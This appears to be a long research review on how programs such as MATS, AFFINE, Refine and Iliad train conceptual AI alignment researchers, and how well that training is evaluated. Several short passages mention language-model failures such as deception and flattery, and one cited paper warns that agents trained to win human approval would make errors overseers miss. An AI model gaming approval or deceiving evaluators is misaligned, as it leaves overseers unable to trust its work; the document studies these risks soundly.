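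The proposal had put participants into stable groups of three to five from the second week, but the plan changed before anyone arrived. Linda Linsefors, one of the five Refine participants and an experienced organiser, thought stable groups were a mistake. An AFFINE organiser who goes by plex also preferred looser groups, arguing that stable groups help people do research together, but that people who are there to learn should keep changing partners so that each can pass on what they know.

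### The order to stop

Participants kept trying to produce something to show for the month. An attendee who commented on the organisers' retrospective said that, halfway through, the organisers called everyone to a compulsory meeting and told them to stop, because they were paying far too much attention to legible output and too little to alignment. The attendee had never heard of another program doing this and was very impressed.

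The organisers later explained that people don't believe you when you say you won't judge them on output. They look for whatever you secretly want and try to provide it. The organisers eventually succeeded by saying outright that they wanted ambitious theory, nothing empirical, and nothing that anyone could expect to get far with in a month.

Participants had some reason for their disbelief. AFFINE had told applicants that about ten of them would go on to a year-long fellowship if funding allowed. It promised to choose fellows partly for how well they helped others learn, but participants would still be competing for places.

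Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on alignment at MIRI for about seven years, anticipated the problem when commenting on the original proposal, warning that regular presentations could create pressure to "publish or perish". One suggested remedy was to give full credit to a participant who presented a basic question, explained how they had kept thinking about it, and said why the obvious answers didn't satisfy them. This seems better than telling people to ignore output because it gives them something else to aim for, and a program could adopt it without new staff.

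### Mayer's objection

Johannes Mayer, who had also tried to teach alignment research, made the sharpest criticism of the proposal. Mayer thought the organisers had no model of how to make people good at it. The organisers promised "deep technical engagement", which Mayer took to mean reading existing work. An alignment researcher has to notice confusion and think it through, look at a problem from new angles when there is no obvious next step, and not give up too early. Mayer found nothing in the plan that would train these skills, and suspected the organisers didn't know what the skills were.

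In Mayer's experience, the main difficulty was getting students to seriously try to solve the hard problem. Some drifted to an interesting but unimportant question. Others studied more mathematics or read everything a particular researcher had written. Mayer had nothing against studying, but thought these students were using it to avoid the problem. Linear algebra may be difficult, but a student learning it knows what to do next. Mayer thought only Wentworth had considered this seriously and tested his ideas on a fair number of people, and that even he had taught only a fraction of the skills. Mayer still expected the seminar to do some good.

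Mateusz Bagiński, the organiser responsible for the research side, replied that the team knew about these difficulties and intended to teach the skills, though he didn't expect most people to acquire them. He said the seminar was meant to help people understand the problem first. Someone who knows the existing work can see which approaches fail and why, and the people who grasped this best would have the following 11 months to learn how to do research. The rest would still be useful, because even a partial understanding improves public debate and policy. Mayer then advised the team to use the seminar to work out what the skills are, so that they might learn how to teach them.

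Bagiński's defence of learning the literature is reasonable, and Shimi reached much the same conclusion after Refine. But Bagiński left most of the skills to be taught in the year-long fellowship, and the private funder had paid only for the seminar. Benson-Tilsen had warned that without such a follow-up, the month's work might go to waste. In June 2026 the organisers were still hoping to set up a longer fellowship.

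AFFINE's next steps suggest that Mayer was largely right. It wants its second seminar, planned for January, to include workshops on research skills, such as proposing ideas and finding the flaws in them. Its list of things to study before then includes Wentworth's MATS program and MIRI's workshops. It also now has help from Mayer, who was one of the 19 mentors.

### Ratings and regrets

A month after the seminar, participants gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem, and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. They were still in touch with about seven people from it. The organisers were pleased with these figures but told readers not to take them seriously.

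A month is too short to judge a long-term effect, and a large change in someone's understanding could be a change for the worse. All five Refine participants had also highly recommended their program. AFFINE's published testimonials are warm, but they are mostly about the company of the people there and the freedom to think. Haru Kim, for instance, valued being able to examine basic assumptions without having to produce anything immediately. The organisers had hoped to provide this freedom, which may be necessary for original work but is not itself a skill.

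The organisers admitted they had got a lot wrong. They thought the purpose should have been clear from the first day, and the material should have started with the hard problems and where current theories fall short. Ngo had advised against too much of this before the seminar, arguing that people have better ideas when they find a problem interesting than when they have just been told it is extremely difficult. The organisers also want fewer scheduled events, more time at whiteboards, and an app that matches people by how they think about a topic rather than which articles they have read.

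The organisers no longer consider it a flaw that several participants wanted to work on policy or public communication. These participants said the month had been much more useful to them than events about governance, and the organisers now plan to invite some people like them deliberately. This is a benefit, but it does little for the shortage of conceptual researchers.

### Which part of research will AI leave to people?

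AFFINE had another reason to teach frame-finding. Its organisers expected AI to master research inside an existing frame first, because people can easily check the answers and so train models on them. Demski had told them that Anthropic's Claude 4.8 had passed a tipping point, and that people could now just keep making progress with it. The organisers concluded that progress would soon depend on people who could find the right questions.

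In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide good evidence for the first half of this argument. They asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce each of ten known failures of language models, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score, repeating this for up to 48 hours.

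The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. A method that raised a model from 40 to 70 on a 100-point test achieved half of it. The agents had three to five tests for each failure, and the scores were combined so that if one or more tests showed no improvement, the overall score was zero.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. They covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison was unequal because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also had little to beat on three of the seven failures, where no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general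 abilities.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas didn't help. Choosing which idea to try is part of research taste, so agents may already need less human taste than AFFINE assumed when a problem is this well specified. Training people to invent such fixes therefore looks like a poor use of scarce mentors.

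The experiment doesn't test the second half of the argument, because people had already found the questions. The agents had to treat deception as stating something the model privately knows to be false, and hallucination as making claims that a given source doesn't support. Somebody had to draw this distinction and build tests for it before an agent could improve a score. Chen and colleagues propose that people continue to choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones.

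Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give reasons to doubt that the division will last. They separate crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts disagree about what a good answer is. Like AFFINE, they think alignment contains many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is unreliable. But they describe a later stage in which AI agents also invent new research paradigms and measures, while people evaluate the results much as a funding body does. Agents trained to win human approval would then tend to make the mistakes that people fail to notice.

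On this view, AI produces the questions and frames too, and the scarce skill is telling whether they are any good. AFFINE's organisers made a similar point when they wrote that it is very hard to evaluate intellectual work you couldn't do yourself.

That is also the best argument for Iliad's exercises, even though AI can now do most of them. When an applicant asked whether a physics degree and some proof-based mathematics would be enough, an organiser said yes and joked that "Claude can fill in the rest". Claude can supply a missing proof. But the disputed passage on coherence went wrong when it generalised from the trading example to all agents, and a student who had never worked with the assumptions behind utility theory would have had trouble noticing the error, whether a person or an AI had written the passage.

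## What does a written curriculum pass on that apprenticeship does not, and the reverse?

A written curriculum is good for passing on knowledge and individual habits, and anyone can read it. Apprenticeship is better for passing on judgement about what to work on, but a mentor only has time for a few people. All six programs combined the two, in very different proportions.

| Program | What is written down | Who gives feedback | How long it lasts | How many it reaches | What a trainee should produce |
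| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI, 2015–2020 | A reading guide, a research agenda and problem sets | MIRI's researchers | Two or three weeks in summer, or about ten weeks as an intern | 14 to 30 summer fellows a year from 2016 to 2018; nine interns in 2018 | A personal view of the problem, then original research |
| Wentworth's stream, 2022 | Nearly all the exercises, and a study guide | Mostly a partner, sometimes Wentworth | Three weeks of exercises, later six | About a dozen people in the summer | A plan for a research project |
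| Refine, 2022 | Readings, and Shimi's essays on his two main ideas | Shimi | Three months | Five | A new research bet |
| PIBBSS fellowship, from 2022 | Readings on AI risk | Usually one mentor each, plus the organisers | Three months | 12 to 20 a year up to 2024 | A research project, preferably written up |
| Iliad Intensive, 2026 | Notes and exercises for 20 days | Teachers, classmates and the answers themselves | Three or four weeks | 16 in the first class, with several more classes the same year | Solved problems and proofs |
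| AFFINE seminar, 2026 | A list of topics with readings | Other participants and 19 mentors | One month | 30 | A better understanding of the problem |

How much a program can write down depends largely on what its trainees have to produce. An Iliad student who derives a formula can check it against the notes, but a Refine participant had to come up with an original idea. There was no written answer to check it against, so the feedback had to come from Shimi.

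### Building a laser from papers

The best-known evidence for apprenticeship comes from attempts to copy the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. It looked fairly simple to build, and papers describing it soon followed. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists in Britain and North America who were trying to copy it, and reported in 1974 that no group had succeeded from written sources alone. Every successful group had been in touch with someone who had already built a working laser. Talking to someone who only knew about the laser wasn't enough, and some groups failed even with the right contacts.

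Collins later described one way this can happen. An experimenter does something in a particular way without realising it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing. In the TEA laser, one electrical lead had to be short. Early builders didn't know this, but people who copied a working laser closely enough ended up with a short lead anyway. Once physicists understood the reason, they could put the instruction in one sentence.

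Some tacit knowledge is tacit only because nobody has noticed it yet. The habit of picturing examples went unnoticed until Wentworth saw that his apprentice lacked it.

Collins studied only a small number of laboratories. Some of them were rivals and held details back, so part of what was missing from the papers was secret rather than tacit. A bigger difficulty in applying his result to alignment is that his visitors could see a laser that worked, while nobody can yet tell which of a senior conceptual researcher's habits are useful. A trainee who copies everything the researcher does will copy the useless habits too.

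### Students of prizewinners

In *Scientific Elite* (1977), Harriet Zuckerman, another sociologist, studied 92 Nobel laureates who had done their prizewinning work in the United States. Forty-eight of them had worked under an older laureate as students or junior colleagues. In interviews, laureates tended to say that these mentors had taught them standards for good work and a sense of which problems mattered, but few facts or techniques. Alignment researchers use the word "taste" for something similar.

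But famous scientists can choose the most promising students, and ambitious students seek them out, as Zuckerman stressed. Laureates can also nominate people for the prize. The 48 might have done equally good work under other teachers, whether or not they won the prize.

Later research has found the same pattern without explaining it. *Mentorship, memory, and honor* cites a network analysis in which Nobel laureates had significantly more laureates among both their academic ancestors and their students. Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?* describes a study of scientific prizes in general, which found that the number of prizes has grown but only a small elite wins more than one. That concentration could reflect connections as easily as training.

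*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) tried to separate the effect of teaching from that of reputation. It used records of who had trained whom for nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. It compared students whose mentors would later win a prize with students whose mentors had similar records at the time but never won one. The students couldn't have chosen their mentors for prizes not yet awarded. Students of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win a prize themselves, to enter the US National Academy of Sciences or to become a star in their field, which Chemistry World describes as being among the most cited 25%.

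Their method, coarsened exact matching, sorts people into groups with roughly similar records and compares them only within each group. It can't match people on anything the records leave out. Suppose ten supervisors have equally good records and one is about to do outstanding work. A student with good taste may notice this in conversation and choose that supervisor. This student would probably do better than the other supervisors' students even if the supervisor taught nothing. Researchers would have to assign students to supervisors at random to rule this out.

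Uzzi's explanation is that mentors pass on tacit knowledge, and Kellogg Insight reports that he worried remote work during the pandemic would make this harder. His explanation may be right, but a record of careers and papers can't show what mentors and students did together.

Ma and colleagues also found that students did best when they studied their own topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentor. This partly eases Shimi's concern that apprentices inherit their mentor's picture of the problem, because the most successful students seem to have kept the skill and changed the topic. But the picture Shimi worried about is more basic than a topic. A chemist who changes topics still relies on the chemistry the mentor taught, which does no harm because the chemistry is right.

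A second mentor with a different outlook might help. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 life scientists who had one mentor during their doctorate and another afterwards. Those whose two mentors did dissimilar research, and whose own papers drew on both, were more likely to stay in academic research. The second mentor had more influence than the first. This might mean that apprenticeship works better once people know the basics, which is the order Iliad uses, or it might be because the second mentor writes the reference for the next job.

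The study counted people as having stayed in academia if they had gone on to train at least one student or junior researcher. About 60% hadn't, including anyone who did excellent work in a company. Trainees who resembled their mentors more closely were more likely to stay, while the most successful people in the other study had moved away from their mentors' topics. The two results need not agree, because the other study measured success by prizes.

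*A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) covers more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics, which is closer to agent foundations, and in related parts of physics and chemistry. Those with several doctoral supervisors did better than those with one. When the supervisors had very different expertise, their students were more likely to go on to train many students of their own, but also more likely to train none. If this carries over to alignment, giving each trainee two mentors who disagree should lead to more failures as well as more originality. That seems a good trade for a field short of new ideas. But people who seek out unlike mentors may be more adventurous to begin with, and neither study can rule this out.

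### What an exercise can teach

An apprentice can't see what an expert is keeping in mind. In *MATS Models*, Wentworth writes that all his exercises train people to keep track of some extra information while they do something else. In one, two people estimate how long each part of a program will take, assuming a billion steps a second, and then run the program. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers in the obvious way takes a billion multiplications, so it should take very roughly a second. If it takes an hour, they have misunderstood something. Experienced programmers often make such estimates silently, and a newcomer could sit beside one for months without noticing.

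People can run this exercise without Wentworth and change the exercises that don't work for them. In *How (not) to choose a research project*, Garrett, Chu and Johannes, who were trainees in the summer 2022 group, describe doing this with the alignment game tree. They found that most objections in the tree applied to only one proposal, so it was little help in deciding what to work on.

Three people each drew a tree of problems alone, with "Alignment" at the top, everything that makes alignment hard below it, and below each of those the problems that somebody would have to solve first. They merged the three trees, looked for problems that many branches shared, and then extended the tree and merged it again. They had not read other people's proposals, to avoid copying them, but later thought they should have drawn a second tree after doing the reading. Because they published both the method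 and its faults, another group can start from their work.

Even taste can be partly written down. Wentworth explained how he judges projects in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*. The post grew out of a MATS session in which he commented on trainees' ideas, according to *Content and takeaways from SERI MATS training program*, Rohan's record of the later course. His principles include working directly on the hardest parts of alignment and looking inside a neural network instead of only testing its behaviour. Wentworth thought the principles captured about 80% of the value, and that he couldn't easily explain all the intuitions behind the rest.

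Once he published them, other researchers could argue with them. In the comments, Shimi warned that people can become attached to a neat definition and stop seeing what it leaves out. An apprentice might not say this to a mentor, and if they did, only the people present would hear it.

### What a mentor adds

Two of Wentworth's principles guard against opposite mistakes. He intends the first, turning vague concepts into precise ones, for people who stay abstract and never define anything. The second, working out which concepts fit a system instead of assuming them, is for people who grab the first definition that comes to hand. For example, to find where a neural network stores a concept, researchers could change one thing in its training environment and see what changes in the network, an idea Wentworth credits to Chu. Readers have to know which mistake they tend to make, and many won't,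 but a mentor who has seen their work can tell them.

Garrett and colleagues also show how people can learn the parts of a skill without being able to combine them. They first tried to find a general method for turning fuzzy concepts into exact mathematical ones, with roundness as an easy test case. They dropped the project after reading a probability textbook and talking to another researcher. They then tried to develop a better version of information theory, using tools such as logical induction. When Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how this would solve alignment, they didn't have a good one, so they dropped that project too.

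Wentworth's exercises train people to ask for concrete examples more than they train any other habit, and these three had already been through his training. They had presumably asked other people for examples many times, but they still needed someone else to ask for one from their own project. That one conversation may have saved them months.

A mentor's judgement is also easy to misread. When the group described their first project to Wentworth, he said it was the best he had heard yet, which excited them, but they later decided the project was silly. They explain in a footnote that it was among the first projects he had looked at and the others were even worse. Someone who had worked with Wentworth for a year would probably have known how to interpret the remark, whereas a written score out of ten would have helped even a stranger.

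This kind of help takes a lot of a mentor's time, and apprentices can pick up the mentor's mistakes without anyone having to defend them. In 2022 Wentworth thought the most common error in the field was to leave the hard parts of alignment to a future AI, and his apprentices would probably have learned to dismiss any such plan without examining it. By 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had found that AI agents could outperform human researchers' ideas for reducing several well-defined failures of language models. Wentworth could reply that these failures were never the hard parts, and he may be right, but an apprentice who had learned only to reject such plans would have trouble judging whether he is.

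### Training a "shoulder John"

One of Wentworth's exercises tries to teach a mentor's judgement directly through a shoulder advisor, an imagined person who comments on what you are doing, like the angel and devil on a cartoon character's shoulders. In *Shoulder Advisors 101* (2021), former CFAR instructor Duncan Sabien explains how to develop one. You picture the person in the room, listening to what you have just said, and let them react. Later you ask the real person what they would have said and why, and correct the imagined version.

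In the "shoulder John" exercise, people presented ideas to Wentworth, and the trainees tried to predict his feedback. Wentworth spent two days on this, plus the day on Yudkowsky.

The exercise avoids the slow feedback that makes conceptual research hard to learn, because Wentworth can say within minutes what he thinks of an idea. A program could also use it to test trainees. Suppose a trainee predicts which of two projects Wentworth will prefer and is right about 15 pairs out of 20. Someone guessing would do at least that well about 2% of the time, so the trainee has almost certainly learned something. But they have learned to predict Wentworth's preferences, which they could do just as well if his taste were bad.

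Something useful does seem to get across. Garrett, Chu and Johannes ran out of ideas while listing rules for choosing a project. Chu then put on a hat that stood in for Wentworth's, pretended to be him and added five more rules within a few minutes. So Chu knew things that ordinary brainstorming hadn't brought out. It's less clear that they came from Wentworth, because pretending to be any experienced researcher might have worked as well.

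An imagined mentor can also be very shallow. Sabien describes installing himself in students' heads during a one-hour lecture by repeating a single question, "do you know what you are doing and why you are doing it?", and having them say it to themselves in his voice. About once a quarter, someone writes to say that the imagined Sabien appeared when they needed him. They gained a useful question, but probably learned little about how Sabien would answer it. Predicting Wentworth's response to many different projects should teach more, especially if he explains where the predictions went wrong.

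The shoulder exercises also take a lot of Wentworth's time. He expected most of his course to work for many more people, but he advised most groups not to copy these exercises because they were relatively time-consuming. A written version might take less of his time. He could publish fifty short proposals with his comments, and readers could predict his comments before reading them. They couldn't ask him questions, but in a few years they could see which of his verdicts had held up.

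Copying one person's taste could lead a whole group to reject the same good idea. Wentworth's argument against funding every newcomer was that most of them start from the same few bad ideas, so funders don't get the independent bets they hope for. Trainees who all consult the same "shoulder John", an imagined Wentworth, will have this problem with the ideas they reject. Suppose a good idea looks unpromising enough that any one judge has an even chance of rejecting it. Twelve people judging independently would all reject it only once in 4,096 cases, but twelve relying on the same shoulder John would all reject it half the time.

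Keeping the John model separate from their own views may have given trainees some protection. The day with Yudkowsky gave them a second advisor, though he and Wentworth agree about much of what makes alignment hard. Sabien recommends choosing advisors who are unlike yourself, which is consistent with the studies of scientists with dissimilar mentors, and he enjoys having an optimist and a naysayer compete to convince him. A trainee in 2022 could have compared Wentworth's views with those of Hubinger, who thought that training AI to help with alignment was a reasonable research direction.

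Sabien also warns that quiet people without strong opinions are hard to imagine this way, while people with a distinctive manner are much easier. A researcher who usually answers "it depends" may have excellent judgement, but a trainee would have trouble learning it from this exercise.

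## How good is the evidence that this training works?

The evidence shows that participants value these programs and that many go on to work in AI safety. None of the programs has published a comparison between its trainees and similar people who didn't attend, so it's unclear whether the training made anyone a better conceptual researcher.

### Surveys and organisers' verdicts

Participants nearly always rate these programs highly. MATS trainees in winter 2023–24 rated their likelihood of recommending the program 9.2 out of 10 on average, and AFFINE's participants gave 9.1. All five people at Refine highly recommended it, although Shimi scored it 0 out of 5. A funder can't use ratings this uniform to judge which program teaches best.

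An exit survey can show whether people felt supported and which sessions they would keep, but it is much less useful for measuring skill. The MATS trainees thought their research taste had risen by 1.35 points on a ten-point scale, but people with poor taste are bad at judging their own. Trainees may also hesitate to criticise an organisation whose staff could recommend them for a job. MATS noticed a related problem with mentors, who helped decide which trainees could stay on. This gave trainees a reason to hide their difficulties from them, so MATS hired separate support staff who took no part in those decisions.

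Even a real improvement could have another cause. When MATS asked the same group what they would otherwise have done that winter, 24% said alignment research on their own and 13% said alignment research with a different mentor, and these people would probably have improved somewhat without MATS.

Organisers know the participants' work well, but they are also judging themselves. Shimi's score is more believable than most because it made his own program look bad. Still, five people are too few to show much about the method. If each participant independently had the same chance p of succeeding, the chance of all five failing would be (1 − p)⁵, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.45. So Refine's result is compatible, at 95% confidence (one-sided), with a true success rate of up to about 45%. To rule out a rate above 10%, Shimi would have needed 29 participants and no successes.

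A good program can also look unsuccessful by chance if it has few trainees. In a comment under *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, MATS staff thought it plausible that the top one to five of 60 trainees accounted for most of the impact. If each trainee has a 5% chance of doing outstanding work, a program with 20 trainees will have no outstanding ones about 36% of the time.

### Mentors' ratings

MATS has by far the most data. The most detailed source is an unsigned analysis of its records (MATS, 2026), written in May to help plan the selection of autumn trainees. Mentors' average ratings of four groups, from summer 2024 to early 2026, stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10.

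MATS staff and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed publicly about whether MATS trainees were getting better. Staff had said that mentors' ratings were consistently rising. Habryka thought the typical trainee had become worse with each group, and that half of them couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. These steady averages don't show the rise, but they aren't good evidence against Habryka either, because mentors may rate trainees against others they have just supervised, and MATS agreed that its mentors increasingly cared about carrying out research rather than about AI safety strategy.

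Mentors score each trainee on subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single underlying factor explains 60–69% of the variation in these scores. The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score. Another explanation is that capable trainees are good at most things. Either way, the scores probably wouldn't show it if a trainee became much better at choosing problems but at nothing else, especially since none of the four measures that skill.

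### Papers and careers

*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that 446 people have been through MATS and have co-authored more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations. This shows that trainees finish work that other researchers use. But these counts favour research that can produce a paper in a few months, and they don't include the work of a theorist who spends the summer discovering why an idea fails.

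Publication rates also depend on what counts as a publication. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 75% of the 36 people who stayed on after the main program published something, counting forum posts and code. Conferences accepted work from 57% of those who published. MATS had also selected these people twice, once for the program and again for the extension.

The career figures usually given for MATS are that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded a start-up in the field. In another announcement, MATS limits both figures to people who finished before 2025. This is reasonable because recent trainees have had little time to find a job, but it leaves out the newest and largest groups.

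The results of a survey in the third quarter of 2025 look even better, but only 123 people answered, well under half of all alumni, and successful people are probably more likely to reply. In MATS's breakdown of 106 of the answers, about 95% of respondents were at AI safety organisations and about 81% were at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI. Someone on a lab's safety team could count as both, but 81% is hard to believe, so the categories may contain mistakes.

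Respondents to the same survey also reported how MATS had helped them. The most common answer was research or technical skill, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30, professional connections with 24 and a reference from their mentor with 21. The last three would help people get jobs even if they had learned nothing.

Alumni sometimes say what would have happened without the program. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, one respondent wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without MATS. This is better evidence than a job title, though it is one person's opinion and Apollo's work is mostly empirical.

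Several programs can also claim the same success. MATS lists Simplex and Timaeus among its alumni's start-ups. PIBBSS affiliates founded Simplex, the computational mechanics organisation, and a Refine participant announced Timaeus. Adding up the programs' successes would count both organisations twice.

### How much of MATS is theory?

Theory has become a much smaller part of MATS. By one commenter's count, six mentors in winter 2022–23 worked on agent foundations or something close to it, including Wentworth, Soares and Kosoy. A year later, 52% of the final presentations were about interpretability. *MATS Mentor Selection* lists "agency" as one of five tracks for winter 2024–25. In late 2025 the same commenter found five agency mentors, but only two were trying to work out what agency is. The other three studied practical AI agents or the consciousness and welfare of AI systems.

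For summer 2026, MATS applicants could choose a track in theory, empirical research, policy, technical governance or computing infrastructure. By then MATS had about 100 mentors. It has not published a consistent count of theorists, so outsiders can't work out their exact share. MATS staff say the proportion of strongly conceptual trainees seems to have fallen, though they think the number has grown with the program.

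MATS's figures are limited evidence about conceptual training, because the 80% career figure would barely change even if every recent theory trainee had left the field.

### What mentors and employers wanted

A contractor for MATS interviewed seven current and former mentors about their trainees from summer and autumn 2022. The mentors said many trainees got discouraged when they couldn't quickly find a promising direction. When stuck, they often struggled alone for too long instead of emailing someone or asking another trainee. Some used their short meetings badly because they couldn't briefly explain what they had done and where they needed help.

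Mentors also wanted trainees to have a detailed, concrete picture of how AI could go wrong, but they disagreed about how people get one. One mentor thought there was no good substitute for working closely with someone who already has one. Others stressed long periods of thinking alone, and some thought trainees read too little. So the mentors didn't agree that apprenticeship was the best way to teach this, even though they were all running apprenticeships.

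The interviews are now mainly of historical interest because MATS has since expanded its support. Each trainee in 2026 has a dedicated research manager, who can help with several of these problems. But the complaint about getting stuck without a clear direction is probably still relevant to theorists, since this is a normal part of conceptual research.

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 researchers, funders and leaders of organisations about whom they wanted to hire. It sorted researchers into three types:

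- **Connectors** develop original ideas that link theory to experiments. MATS's examples included Christiano and Hubinger.
- **Iterators** run many experiments quickly and learn from each one.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

Nearly everyone wanted iterators, and growing organisations also needed amplifiers. Few wanted connectors, because most small organisations already had a founder with a vision to pursue. One interviewee said a new person's ideas "would have to be really good", because few of the many people with ideas had good ones.

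MATS concluded that connectors were the hardest to develop. They need a long time to absorb other people's views and test their own in argument with experienced researchers, and they produce little in that time. They are also hard to recognise, and most interviewees thought the only reliable method was for several experts to talk with a candidate over some weeks. MATS decided to favour iterators when choosing trainees and, for connectors, to treat the program as more of a residency.

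The study measured demand for employees, which is different from what the field needs. One reader compared it to asking companies how many chief executives they want. People with a new research direction often have to start an organisation because no existing one is pursuing it. "Connectors" are also not the same as conceptual researchers. MATS expected most connectors to be able to run experiments, and it left most purely theoretical work out of the study.

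The demand for iterators has probably changed most since 2024. AI agents can now run many experiments on their own, as they did for Chen, Wen and Kirchner. By late 2025, MATS staff expected AI to take over some of the iterators' work and thought connectors might become more valuable as their ideas became easier to test. If so, the field now most needs connectors, whom MATS found hardest to train.

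### Do experts agree on what good work is?

Any better evidence will depend on someone judging the trainees' research, so it matters whether good judges agree. The best estimate of how much they agree in AI safety comes from TASTE, the test in which researchers scored AI-written proposals. Baig and colleagues had four people score each set of proposals and then discuss it in two pairs. They measured agreement between the pairs, so people couldn't raise it just by persuading their partner.

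Discussion alone didn't help overall. Agreement across all judgments was 49% afterwards, still close to chance. Agreement rose only on judgments people felt strongly confident about, from 59% to 68%. The 68% comes from about 60 comparisons, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

The 77% estimate for the clearest pairs includes many cases where different people had scored the two proposals, which adds noise because some people give higher scores than others. When Baig and colleagues looked only at the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they found 83% agreement.

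These figures may be lower than careful experts would produce. A reader of the LessWrong post by Baig and colleagues worked out that each proposal got about ten minutes of reading and discussion. The ten raters had between six months and four years of experience.

The most common cause, behind 23% of disagreements, was different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. Another 21% came from people weighing importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Agreement may be lower on conceptual work, since experiments can settle fewer of the factual disagreements.

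Experts may agree more easily about arguments than about whole projects. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of positions in AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects where nobody can look up the right answer. Raters scored each critique on how central its target was, how successfully it attacked that target and whether its claims were correct, then gave it an overall score from 0 to 1.

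One of the positions is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Three raters gave scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 to the critique that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is weak because that premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. The same raters gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to a better critique, that the second premise contains the moral claim because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

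They could agree about this even if they disagreed on whether anyone can derive morality from facts. But Cooper and colleagues chose the example and acknowledge that the ratings are partly subjective. Cooper rated 946 of the critiques and the next most active rater only 211, which means much of the dataset reflects one person's judgment. Still, the example suggests that a test of conceptual skill should include specific arguments as well as research proposals.

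### A test that programs could run

A program could ask applicants for a short research proposal before it chooses anyone. A year later, it could ask for another from the people it narrowly admitted and those it narrowly rejected. Researchers who hadn't taught any of them would rate all the proposals without knowing who wrote them or when. If the admitted group improved more, the training would be a likely reason. Filling the last few places by lottery would make the comparison fairer, because it would remove any difference the selectors had noticed between the two groups.

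MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026 and put about 63 people on a waiting list, so it already has a comparison group. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are probably quite similar. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that information from applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings for three groups of trainees. The analysis covers only people who got in, but it suggests that selectors can't predict performance very precisely.

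The main problem is that expert judgment is noisy. Suppose that, after training, the admitted person's proposal is really better in 70% of pairs. With perfect raters, a program would need about 37 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (at the 5% level, one-sided). If a rater recognises the better proposal only 75% of the time, the admitted person wins 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 60%, of the comparisons, and the program needs about 150 pairs. Using the majority verdict of three raters reduces this to about 80, if their errors are independent.

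With 80 pairs, three raters who each spent half an hour on each of the 320 proposals would need 480 hours in total. That is a lot, but it is a third of the 1,440 hours that mentors would spend meeting each of 120 trainees for an hour a week over 12 weeks. A small program such as AFFINE would have to combine several groups or share the test with other programs.

MATS already grades trainees' research plans, but the grades have correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive groups, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlation with later publications was about zero. The grades may measure something that mentors and publications miss, or they may be mostly noise. A program should first have two sets of raters score some of the same proposals, and continue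 only if they agree reasonably well.

Applicants' misuse of AI also makes research taste harder to test. In 2026 MATS gave 393 applicants a research-taste test that asked them to evaluate an imaginary research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, mentors shortlisted 47% of those in the top category and 12% of those in the bottom one. So a program can test taste in hundreds of people, although this test predicted mentors' choices rather than the quality of later research. MATS also flagged 24 people for misusing AI, and their average score was almost the same as the top category's.

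AI can also write passable proposals. Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round in December 2025. One came 37th of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. Applicants would therefore have to write under supervision, or answer a rater's questions about their proposal afterwards.

The program would also have to pay rejected applicants to write the second proposal, or mainly the most motivated would reply. Some would have joined other programs by then, so the test would show how much better this program is than the next best option. Trained people might also score well just by using their mentors' vocabulary. Using raters from different schools of thought or adding a second task would reduce this risk.

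For that task, everyone could get the same ten short arguments, some with a known gap, and say where each one fails. The disputed passage on coherence in Iliad's notes would be a good one to include. Raters would probably agree more about these answers than about proposals, so the test could work with fewer people. It would measure only how well people find flaws, so a program meant to produce new ideas would still need the proposals.
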